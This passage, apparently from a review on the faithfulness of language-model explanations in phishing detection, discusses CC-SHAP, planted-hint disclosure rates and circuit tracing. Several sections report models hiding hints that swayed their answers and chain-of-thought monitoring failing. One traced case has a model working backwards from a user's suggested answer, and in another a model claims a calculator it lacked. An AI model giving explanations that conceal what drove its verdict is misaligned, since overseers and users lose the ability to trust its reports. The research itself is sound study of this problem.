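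Ji and Kim's experiments with examples support this explanation. One version of the logo test included the Chase bank logo in the prompt, with a sample answer that cited the visible word "CHASE" and the arrangement of four shapes. Janus's score at the lowest temperature hardly changed, from 78.4 to 78.1 per cent. But words about text appeared in 86 per cent of its failed answers, up from 57, and words about authentication and identity appeared in 22 per cent, down from 63. DeepSeek-VL2 wrote about layout in 85 per cent of its failed answers, up from 46, while its score rose by only about one point. The models may have copied the style of the example, which is a simpler explanation than that they used different cues and were right about as often.

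### Colour words without any colour

Models given only a web address had no colours to look at, but GPT-4.1 still used a word from the colour and style group in 5,271 of its 13,619 failed answers (38.7 per cent). When given HTML, which can contain colour settings, it did so in 19.2 per cent of its failed answers.

GPT-4.1 did not necessarily invent colours thousands of times in the address-only test. The test is a negative control, meaning that the cue can't be present, so anything a model writes about it must have another origin. There are several possible origins, and some of them don't involve invention.

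One is denial, where an answer such as "there is no logo or colour scheme to identify the brand" contains words from the group and is true. Ji and Kim describe a case where GPT-4.1 received the address deliveryagents.github.io/keghdyg, from a page that imitated Facebook, and concluded that there was no clear brand. They count this as a failure because the right answer was Facebook, but the conclusion was sensible for that address. An answer like this can reasonably list what is missing.

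The group's vocabulary is another problem because it includes "design", "scheme", "lowercase" and "style" as well as "blue" and "red". "Scheme" is also the technical name for the "https" at the start of an address, and letters in an address can be lowercase. If a model reads the name in a logo and describes its font as bold, the answer counts towards colour and style even though the model relied on the text.

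In the version of the address test that included a worked example, GPT-4.1 used colour and style words in 48 per cent of its failed answers but, by subtraction from the overall count, in only about 8 per cent of its correct ones. This gives some support to the denial theory, that the model mostly used these words to say what it lacked. But invented details could also be more common in wrong answers, so the figures don't show which explanation is right. To find out, someone would have to read a random sample of the 5,271 answers and sort the denials from the inventions.

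Janus's results are harder to explain. When it saw only a page's address, adding an example to the prompt raised the share of its failed answers that used colour and style words from 5 to 61 per cent. Janus was also slightly less accurate with the example.

Refusals also distort the counts. Of Llama's failed answers when it received a screenshot and an address, about 50 per cent were refusals and 86 per cent contained a word from at least one group. If both figures describe the same set of answers, at least 36 per cent of the failures were refusals that contained a counted word. Those words aren't evidence of which cues led Llama to a brand, because it didn't name one.

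### Three misread brands

Ji and Kim give three examples of errors by GPT-4.1. In the first, it received HTML from a page that imitated the delivery company DHL and answered "Joinnow.Live", a name that appeared in the page's title as "Joinnow.Live Webinars". In the second, it saw a screenshot of a fake Facebook page and answered "CBS News", which Ji and Kim attribute to its focus on text instead of visual branding. In the third, it saw a Facebook logo and answered "Microsoft", which they attribute to visual theme and colour.

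These attributions are not equally convincing. How strongly an answer points to a cue depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{model used the cue})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{model did not use the cue})}$$

For Joinnow.Live the ratio is enormous, because hardly any model would come up with that name for a DHL imitation unless it had read it in the input. The title is the obvious source, though the same words could also appear further down in the HTML. Deleting the title and asking again would show whether it was responsible. The wrong answer and the title are enough to make this inference without GPT-4.1's explanation.

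The CBS News case is similar if the screenshot showed the words "CBS News". Nothing about Facebook's design suggests an American news broadcaster, so text is by far the most likely source.

The Microsoft case is far weaker. Microsoft is one of the most imitated brands, so a model that can't make out a logo might guess Microsoft for that reason alone. GPT-4.1 could also have reacted to the logo's shape or to a blurred crop. The colour may have caused the mistake, or, like the green on the fake WhatsApp page, it may only have been cited afterwards. Recolouring the logo and asking the model again could test this.

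### Comparing mentions with effects

Word counts cover only half of what a test of faithfulness needs. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, show how to add the other half. They measure two quantities for each concept $C$ in a question $x$, such as a patient's symptoms or a job applicant's age:

- The causal effect, $\text{CE}(x, C)$, is how far the distribution of the model's answers shifts when $C$ changes and everything else in the question stays the same.
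- The explanation-implied effect, $\text{EE}(x, C)$, is the share of the model's explanations that present $C$ as having influenced the answer.

The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation between the two across all its concepts:

$$F(x) = \text{corr}\big(\text{CE}(x, \cdot),\ \text{EE}(x, \cdot)\big)$$

A model scores well if it often cites the concepts that affect its answers and rarely cites the others. On one medical exam question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited the patient's vital signs in every explanation, although their effect was only 0.07. It never cited the patient's mental status on arrival, which had the largest effect, 0.32. Across 30 medical questions, average scores for three models from 2024 or earlier ranged from 0.30 to 0.50, with wide margins of error. On a set of questions designed to reveal social bias, the two GPT models tested regularly cited what the people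 in the question were doing, whether or not it had affected the answer.

Ji and Kim's counts resemble EE but are cruder because they rely on single words. They therefore count a remark that no colours were visible as a claim that colour mattered. Such a remark should not count towards EE, because Matton and colleagues had another language model judge whether an explanation presented a concept as influential.

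Ji and Kim have only the ablation to estimate CE, and it is too coarse because it withholds a whole screenshot or HTML file, whereas the explanations refer to colours, titles and logos. On the Brindlepay page, one would have to change the blue, the title and the logo separately, record how often each change altered the answer, and compare the results with how often the model had cited each cue. If GPT-4.1 cites colour on nearly every page, one can't tell from its citations on which pages colour mattered.

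### Gemini's summaries of wrong verdicts

Ji and Kim used a language model, Gemini, to find the reasons for the wrong phishing verdicts, though not for the misnamed brands. They took up to 100 wrong verdicts of each type from each model's results on phishing pages, and all the wrong verdicts on benign pages. Gemini summarised the reasons from the models' explanations, and Ji and Kim sorted these reasons into seven categories.

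Some of the categories mostly repeat the verdict. In a sample of 100 phishing pages that GPT-4.1 had labelled benign, the reason "no phishing signals" applied to all 100. Ji and Kim conclude that most models miss phishing pages mainly because they detect no clear signs of phishing, but nearly any explanation for a benign label will include a reason like this. Likewise, "insufficient" information applied to all 100 of Gemini's sampled "uncertain" verdicts on phishing pages. Qwen was the exception among the models on missed pages, as none of its explanations fell under "no phishing signals" and 96 of 100 fell under "trusted", the category for sites with consistent branding or a verifiable owner. Qwen may judge pages differently, or only justify the same verdict in a different way.

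The reasons for false alarms are more specific. Gemini wrongly labelled 15 of the 243 benign pages as phishing. Its explanations cited a request for sensitive data on all 15, a mismatch in branding, layout or code on 14, and a suspicious address on 12. Requests for data are a believable cause, since phishing pages make them too. But many of the benign pages that Gemini passed may also have had login forms, and the study doesn't report how often Gemini cited each reason for correct verdicts. Gemini also summarised its own explanations for these 15 pages, so any error in them about why it flagged a page would probably carry over into the summary. Removing the form from each page and asking for a new verdict would be a better test, and would take little work for 15 pages.

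## Comparing the words behind the verdict with the words behind the explanation in phishing e-mails

Single cues are easier to test in an e-mail than on a web page, because researchers can hide one word at a time and see how the verdict changes. Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025) did this with phishing e-mails in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*. They also measured how much each word affected the model's explanation, and compared the two sets of measurements using a score called CC-SHAP.

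### Shapley values

CC-SHAP builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the words of an e-mail, and the winnings are the model's probability that the e-mail is phishing. Dividing this probability among the words takes care because a word's effect depends on which other words are present. The players could also be the logo, title and colours of a web page.

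In a hypothetical e-mail, only the words "urgent" and "password" affect the model's verdict. The model gives a 20 per cent probability of phishing with both words hidden, 30 per cent with only "urgent" visible, 50 per cent with only "password" visible and 90 per cent with both visible. Revealing "urgent" adds 10 percentage points if "password" is hidden and 40 if it is visible, so the Shapley value of "urgent" is the average, 25 points. Revealing "password" adds 30 or 60 points, so its Shapley value is 45. The two values add up to 70 points, which is the rise from 20 to 90 per cent.

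With more words, the average runs over every order in which they could come in. If an e-mail has $n$ words and $v(S)$ is the model's probability when it receives only the words in the set $S$, the value of word $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $j$. A word that never changes the output gets a value of zero, and one that makes phishing seem less likely gets a negative value. A 100-word e-mail has about $10^{30}$ possible sets of words, so researchers estimate the values from a small random sample of them.

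*Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the values to show why a model fine-tuned to detect spam wrongly labelled a message legitimate. Words such as "Security" and "Industry News" had pushed the model towards "legitimate" more strongly than "FREE" and "SPONSOR" had pushed it towards "spam". A maintainer can use that result even if the model never writes an explanation.

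### From the verdict to the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, devised CC-SHAP by applying the same calculation to the explanation. It has four steps:

1. Calculate each input word's Shapley value for the verdict.
2. Divide each value by the sum of all the values' absolute sizes. The result is the word's share of the total influence.
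3. Repeat both steps for every word of the explanation, with $v(S)$ now standing for the probability that the model writes that word. Average the results over the whole explanation.
4. Take the cosine similarity of the two lists, which measures how closely their proportions match.

If $p_j$ is word $j$'s weight for the verdict and $e_j$ its weight for the explanation, the score is

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j p_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

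It ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose an e-mail has three words with verdict weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If their explanation weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is

$$\frac{0.30 + 0.12 + 0.01}{\sqrt{0.46}\,\sqrt{0.42}} \approx 0.98$$

If the explanation weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 instead, the score is $0.21/0.46 \approx 0.46$. The word that mattered most for the verdict now matters least for the explanation, but the score is still well above zero because the cosine of two sets of positive weights can't be negative.

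### Forty e-mails

Kuikel and colleagues calculated CC-SHAP for three small open models on 20 phishing e-mails from a public collection and 20 legitimate ones from the energy company Enron.

| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing | CC-SHAP, legitimate | Phishing caught | Legitimate e-mails passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 40% | 100% |
| Llama 8B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 30% | 100% |
| Wizard 7B | 0.12 | 0.19 | 80% | 95% |

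By this measure, the Llama models' explanations depended on almost the same words as their verdicts, but both models missed most of the phishing e-mails. Wizard caught most of them but scored far lower on the measure. Kuikel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and self-consistency.

The evidence for a trade-off is weak. Catching eight of 20 phishing e-mails is compatible with a true rate of about 22 to 61 per cent, and two of the three models belong to the same family. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, made a similar comparison for more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions. They estimated the words' influence with methods that need less computation, including LIME, which repeatedly hides random parts of an input and fits a linear model to the results. Average scores for right and wrong answers differed by only about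 0.01, which suggests that consistency and accuracy are mostly unrelated.

The table also describes the baseline models, not the versions that Kuikel and colleagues trained to detect phishing. After training, Llama 7B and 8B classified 91 and 93 per cent of the validation e-mails correctly and Wizard 84 per cent, which reversed the order of accuracy. The paper gives no CC-SHAP scores for the trained versions.

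Both baseline Llama models classified every legitimate e-mail correctly. Including the phishing e-mails they missed, Llama 7B answered "legitimate" for 32 of the 40 e-mails and Llama 8B for 34, so they may have leaned towards that answer whatever an e-mail contained. CC-SHAP wouldn't reveal this, because its second step discards the size of the effects. Shapley values of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001 produce the same weights as values a hundred times larger, so a model whose verdict hardly depends on the e-mail can score close to 1.

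The Llama scores are surprisingly high. When Parcalabescu and Frank tested Llama 2 7B, the model in the top row of the table, its average scores on five other tasks were between −0.14 and −0.04 for explanations written after the answer. In Admoni and colleagues' study, two newer Llama models had average cosine scores between 0.02 and 0.16. The gap may arise because long e-mails behave differently from short questions, but Kuikel and colleagues don't discuss it. Another possible cause is a single word or formatting symbol that dominates both lists. For example, weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 score 0.99 against weights of 0.9, 0 and 0.1, although the two lists disagree about everything except the dominant word. Without an explanation for the gap, the score of 0.97 could easily be a product of the set-up.

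### What a high score leaves open

One of the phishing e-mails was a fake customer survey from Chase Bank, sent from an address ending in ".gov". Llama 7B labelled it legitimate, with the explanation that the subject line indicated a Chase survey and the sender's name matched the bank's. Llama 8B and Wizard labelled it phishing, and their explanations both listed the sender's address as the first reason. Llama 7B's explanation had the highest CC-SHAP score, 0.991, compared with 0.900 for Llama 8B's and 0.285 for Wizard's.

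Llama 7B's high score isn't necessarily a mistake, because an explanation can accurately report why a model was fooled. But the score doesn't show that the explanation is accurate. CC-SHAP compares how the words in the e-mail influenced the verdict with how they influenced the explanation, and doesn't take into account what the explanation means. If the word "bank" had a large effect on both, it would raise the score whether the explanation described the mention of a bank as suspicious, reassuring or irrelevant.

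Kuikel and colleagues name "participate", "subscribe" and "update" as words that influenced Wizard's verdict, but its explanation began with the sender's address. The address may also have influenced the verdict, since the paper names only a few words. Testing whether the explanation was faithful would require comparing the reasons in the text with the Shapley values for the verdict. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) does this for financial records by counting how often the features a model lists as important agree with its Shapley values.

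Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency, not faithfulness, and that similar influences on the answer and the explanation are necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Similar influences may not even be necessary. Suppose ".gov" alone drove a verdict, and the model explains this in 60 words that also name the bank and describe the survey. The explanation is faithful, but many other words in the e-mail helped shape it, so averaging over all 60 words could produce a low CC-SHAP score.

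The measurements are open to doubt because the models have to process unnatural text. Kuikel and colleagues replaced hidden words with padding, a filler symbol that normally carries no meaning. An e-mail with half its words missing doesn't look like phishing or ordinary correspondence, so a change in the verdict may be partly due to the gaps. Parcalabescu and Frank count it as an advantage that their method needs no specially written edits, but it still alters the text by hiding words.

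They also found that scores stayed stable across repeated tests, even though the models worded their explanations differently. This partly answers Herrewijnen and colleagues, who warn against treating a single run of a variable model as definitive. But it also suggests that the score depends little on what an explanation says. Admoni and colleagues had a model write five explanations for each answer on one set of questions. On average, the worst of the five had a cosine score of 0.08 and the best 0.09. When the researchers compared only how the words ranked by influence, the averages were 0.05 for the worst and 0.32 for the best. A rank correlation would give the two worked examples above scores of 1 and −1, which describes them better than 0.98 and 0.46.

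The best argument for CC-SHAP is that it needs no human judge. Parcalabescu and Frank agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that people can't tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful. An explanation doesn't score higher on CC-SHAP for being well written or for agreeing with an expert, so the method can assess explanations of wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested whether CC-SHAP, which needs no human judge, distinguishes faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. They gave models false facts that should lead to the same answer for different reasons. For example, a model asked whether Rihanna is a singer should say no if it has been given the "fact" that she is a researcher, and also if the "fact" is that she is a lawyer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only in the first case,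 so a good measure should score it higher there.

For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP picked the faithful one in 35 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the task and the model. Guessing would be right in 50 per cent. Both extremes came from a task about analogies, in which a separate check suggested that the models had often not adopted the false facts. On the other three tasks, CC-SHAP picked the faithful explanation in 47 to 56 per cent of cases. None of the seven measures that Zaman and Srivastava tested beat guessing on every task with both models. These tasks were not about security, but the results give little reason to trust a CC-SHAP score for a single phishing warning.

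### Explanations compared with another classifier

An earlier study of web addresses also compared explanations with measured influences, but it measured the influences on a different system from the one that gave the explanations. Rashid, Ranaweera and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are One-Shot URL Classifiers and Explainers*, had five language models discuss an address in about 40 words and then label it "benign" or "phishing". GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an average F1 score of 0.92.

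To assess the explanations, the researchers trained a separate classifier, URLTran, on thousands of labelled web addresses. They used LIME to find which parts of each address had influenced URLTran, and had the language models list the parts that their explanations treated as benign or suspicious. The overlap score is the number of parts on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. Depending on the data set, 56 to 72 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's scores were at least 0.5, compared with 6 to 8 per cent of Llama 2's.

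None of this tests faithfulness, because what influenced URLTran is not necessarily what influenced GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo could describe the reasons for its verdict perfectly and still name few of the parts of the URL that influenced URLTran. It could also name all of those parts after basing its verdict on something else. When Llama 2 wrongly flagged a genuine American Express URL, it explained that phishing attacks had involved the company before. That may well have been its real reason, but a comparison with an accurate classifier would count against the explanation.

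Rashid and colleagues mostly present the overlap as a test of whether explanations are correct, which is more reasonable. URLTran was almost perfect on addresses from the collection it had trained on, so the parts that influenced it probably help separate phishing from benign addresses in that collection. However, its F1 score fell as low as 0.67 on other collections, so some of those parts may be quirks of one data set. The researchers go too far in saying that the language models often have "the same reasoning" as the classifier.

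The paper's own worked example also casts doubt on the lists of words extracted from the explanations. For the address reciclatex.com/ES/cx/home, a model wrote that the lack of recognisable branding was suspicious but that it leaned towards "benign". The extraction step then listed "com", "ES" and "https" as the benign parts, although the explanation had mentioned none of them. All three were also on the LIME list, which gave an overlap of 0.6.

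### Deleting the evidence a model cites

A newer study compares the evidence a model cites with the same model's verdicts. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to monitor Modbus, a protocol that power grids and factories use to send commands to equipment. They converted each message into a short text with six fields, such as the type of command and the time since the last message, and GPT-4o labelled it "normal" or "critical". In a separate step, GPT-4o received the message with its label, copied out the fields that supported the label, and proposed one change that should reverse the label.

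The researchers then altered the messages and ran the classifier again. When they kept only the cited fields, the verdict stayed the same in 96 per cent of cases. When they removed the cited fields, it changed in 73 per cent. These results are more direct evidence than CC-SHAP provides, because they concern the fields that the explanation names. They also show that a model can identify relevant evidence after giving its verdict.

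Removing the cited fields flipped 95 per cent of "critical" verdicts but only 44 per cent of "normal" ones, for an average of 73 per cent. GPT-4o may judge a message normal because nothing in it looks wrong, and no single field contains that reason. Some verdicts may also have flipped because removing fields damaged the message. GPT-4o had been instructed in the prompt to treat malformed command codes as critical, so a message without its command code might look like an attack. Removing the same number of uncited fields would show how much of the effect came from the damage, but Kong and colleagues report no such comparison.

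GPT-4o usually cited relevant fields, but it was much worse at predicting what would change its verdict. The single change it proposed reversed the label in only 23 per cent of cases, so an engineer could not rely on these suggestions to learn what the classifier would have accepted.

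## Planted cues and internal tracing as tests of self-report

Kong and colleagues deleted evidence that a model had cited. Researchers can instead add a cue of their own and check whether the model mentions it. If the cue changes the answer, they know at least one thing that a faithful explanation should mention. They can also trace the computation inside a model and compare it with the model's explanation.

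### Planting a hint

The usual experiment has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, often a multiple-choice one.
2. The researchers ask the same question with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They count how many of the explanations in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The result is a disclosure rate:

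$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the model acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

If a hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers and the model acknowledges it in 50 of those cases, the acknowledgement rate is 25 per cent. Some answers change by chance, because a model that is unsure may answer differently the second time. To guard against this, the evaluation in *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model gets right without the hint, and it keeps them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

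Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they attributed an answer to an authority or arranged the worked examples in a pattern. These changes shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering, using six types of hint on general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. In a similar test, Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) measured 59 per cent for R1 and 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.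 Reasoning models therefore seem to acknowledge hints more often than older models, but not reliably.

### Twelve models and five hints

Young repeated Anthropic's experiment with 12 openly available reasoning models, 498 questions and more explicit hints. The table shows how often the traces acknowledged each type of hint, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

| Hint | What Young told the model | Disclosure rate |
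|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | It had chosen the target answer in a previous conversation | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believed the target answer was right | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag beside the question listed the target as the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grading system | The automatic grader expected the target answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | Someone had taken the target answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

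Overall, the models disclosed the hint in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, with no clear relation to model size.

For the sixth hint, Young moved the target answer to the first position without adding any text. This changed only 186 answers, and Young left this hint out of the disclosure rates. It is the hint most like a brand colour or a page layout, since it could influence a model without using words. The figures in the table are for cues in plain words, which are probably the easiest for a model to report.

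Young also searched the traces and final answers for words related to the hints. On average, about 87.5 per cent of the traces contained such words, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the hints, but the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so many final answers may have been too short to include it. Either way, a security tool that hides the trace and shows only a short justification could leave out an influence that appears in the trace.

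### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Disclosure rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases counted 74.4 per cent as disclosures. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases without a match raised this to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer and counted 69.7 per cent, the figure given in the main results.

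The gap was widest for the professor's opinion, where the disclosure rate was 97.3 per cent by the phrase search and panel and 53.9 per cent by Claude's judgement. In 883 cases only the phrase search and panel found a disclosure, compared with two where only Claude did. The models almost always mentioned the professor, but often without presenting the opinion as a reason for their answer. The method also changed the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 by the phrase search and panel and seventh by Claude's judgement.

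For a security verdict, the stricter standard is better. A model might write in its trace that a site has a good reputation score, add that the page needs checking on its merits, and then call the page benign because of its tidy layout. If the score decided the verdict, the trace mentions the cause but misrepresents its role.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating a reasoning trace, also called a *chain of thought* (CoT), as an explanation of how a model works. It estimates that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using such traces treated them this way. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that a trace that omits a hint may only be incomplete, since any short text leaves out most of what happens in a network.

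They first reproduced the low disclosure rates. When a hint changed the answers of three small models, at least 80 per cent of the traces failed to acknowledge it. They then sampled many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces would disclose the hint. With a professor's opinion as the hint and 16 traces, the chance was close to 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B but below 50 per cent for the other two models. Sampling more traces barely raised the chance when the hint was a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares.

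This is weaker support for their view than it looks. If a model discloses a hint in a proportion $p$ of its traces, the chance that at least one of $k$ traces does so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.13$ and $k = 16$, the result is 89 per cent, so a model could score that high while omitting the hint from 87 per cent of its traces. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the flat results for the other hints count against this explanation, but a disclosure rate near zero would also produce flat results. Someone reading a phishing warning also sees only one explanation, whereas this score is based on 16.

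Their other experiment is more convincing. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the traces the model writes for each. If $p(x, c)$ is the probability of the hinted answer given a question and a trace, the hint has two average effects:

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The indirect effect measures how the answer changes when the model receives the trace it wrote under the hint's influence, but not the hint itself. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. The reasoning therefore helped to produce the answer and was not just added afterwards.

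The reasoning trace could still mislead a reader about where the reasoning came from. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a hidden cue can influence many small choices while a model reasons, such as which considerations to raise. Every step may look sensible, so checking the logic won't expose the cue. For example, a poor reputation score could lead a model to dwell on a page's spelling mistakes and ignore its correct address. The spelling mistakes would then have contributed to the verdict, but the trace would omit why the model focused on them.

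The measurements also have a problem. The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect disclosures matched their own labels 80 per cent of the time, but only 36 per cent of the disclosures it flagged were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. Their conclusions held when they repeated the main comparisons with other faithfulness measures on traces that contained no hint-related words.

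### When a model needs its reasoning

A reasoning trace may be more informative when the model can't reach the answer without it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggest that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor models, even if they omit some influences.

*LLM CoTs remain monitorable* supports this with tests of newer models. Each was more likely to follow a simple hint without disclosing it than to choose the same answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Complex hints hardly increased how often the models chose the hinted answer.

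The more encouraging result probably doesn't apply to a reputation score, because the score is a simple hint. A model can get from "94 out of 100, safe" to "benign" without written reasoning.

Even when a model needs its reasoning trace to solve a task, the trace can omit an important influence on the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes a difficult medical task in which the model had to reason in writing to reach its diagnosis. The patient's sex strongly influenced the answers, but the traces almost never mentioned it. A likely explanation is that the model needed the trace to work through the symptoms but could take the patient's sex into account without writing anything. Similarly, a phishing detector might need its trace to analyse a script but use a reputation score without mentioning it.

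Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also rationalised biased answers to naturally worded questions without hints.

### Cues in pictures

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that models that process images rarely mentioned subtle cues in images compared with explicit cues in text, even when they had reasoning training. If this holds for web pages, a phishing detector would be more likely to report the effect of a scanner's written label than that of a familiar brand colour.

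*Beyond What They Say* (2026) planted cues in the image, the text or both, sometimes pointing to different answers. Adding a misleading text cue could lead models to acknowledge cues more often but also to make more of the errors the cues encouraged. A test therefore needs to report both how often models acknowledge cues and how often they make those errors.

Models can rely on text even when a question appears to be about the picture. In *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), covering up to 75 per cent of the visual evidence reduced the accuracy of large commercial models only slightly. The models probably took much of the information they used from the wording and format of those questions.

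### Tracing an addition

A planted cue can show that something influenced an answer, but not how it did so inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a more readable replacement for parts of the model. Its units, called *features*, often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "a number ending in 6".
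2. For a single prompt, draw a graph of how the active features influence each other and the answer.
3. Group related features by hand to make the graph understandable.
4. Suppress or swap groups of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. The graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One added a number near 36 to one near 60 and estimated the sum at about 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

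When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This description was partly right, because the traced computation did look up 6 + 9, but it left out the rough estimate and included a carrying step that was not in the graph.

According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, the model may have learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people, but developed its method for doing it separately during training. A phishing detector could have the same problem. Security guides tell readers to compare the logo with the address, so a model could learn to give that reason whether or not it makes the comparison.

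Experiments on the original model give some support to the traced method. In another prompt, the model used the same 6 + 9 features to complete a publication date as 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced them with features for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998, which ends in the same digit as the sum of 9 + 9.

They also traced the model's response to a planted hint. The model had to calculate the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly, and multiply the result by 5. The user suggested the final answer was 4. The graph showed the model working backwards from 4 to write 0.8 as the supposed cosine. Suppressing the relevant features made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written reasoning led to those instead.

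### What a trace of the computation can establish

A successful intervention of this kind is good evidence that a particular internal path contributed to an answer, but showing that nothing else contributed is much harder. In another cosine example, the model claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues still couldn't rule out a calculation that their method had missed.

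The replacement model only approximates the original. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, and these determine what information moves from one part of the text to another. The graph could therefore show how the hint of 4 led to 0.8, but not why the model used the hint. With a security prompt, researchers might trace how a reputation score led to the word "benign" without learning why the model gave the score priority over the page.

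The published examples are also selected successes, as the researchers gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's summary, understanding a prompt of tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, and the HTML of a web page can be far longer. For now, tracing is better suited to investigating a few puzzling verdicts than to checking every warning.

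### Tracing images and logos

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, applied a similar method to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that accepts images. They gave it a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet". When they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, the output changed to concepts related to Earth. Features that combined visual and verbal meaning appeared only from about layer 20 of 34.

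In principle, researchers could use the same kind of swap to test whether a detector recognised Brindlepay by its logo. But Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on the replacement model rather than the original Gemma, so their evidence is weaker than the arithmetic study's. Their maps of which image regions mattered also sometimes missed the relevant one.

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced words in image captions to small regions of the picture. If the same method worked on a phishing warning, it could show that the word "logo" depended on the part of the screenshot that contains the logo. That would help explain why the model wrote the word, but the verdict might still depend on something else.

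*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) includes a simpler way to divide credit between an image and its text. The method blanks out the image and the text, first separately and then together, measures how much less likely the model's output becomes, and calculates a Shapley value for each. Applied to the verdict alone, it could show how much a screenshot contributed compared with the text, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the logo from that of the colours.

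The most relevant work on logos is by Li and colleagues, who found that the models they tested often claimed to read a brand name in a logo that had no text. They looked for the source of this error in LLaVA-1.6, an open model that made it on about two thirds of wordless logos. LLaVA has a component that translates the output of its image-processing part into a form its text-writing part can use. The researchers set to zero the 32 dimensions of this component's output that best predicted the error. False reports of text fell by 29.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logos with real text fell by 3.2. Zeroing 32 random dimensions changed almost nothing.

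The experiment is good evidence that part of the error arises before LLaVA starts to write. A statement such as "the logo reads Brindlepay" can therefore come from an internal signal that confuses a symbol with a name. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between logos of different colours, so colour doesn't seem to cause this error. They did not test whether colour affects a phishing verdict.

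### A proposed test for security tools

Security prompts often contain hints, such as a reputation score or the label from an earlier scanner. Desolda and colleagues used false scan results to measure how much such hints can sway a verdict, but they did not test whether the model discloses them.

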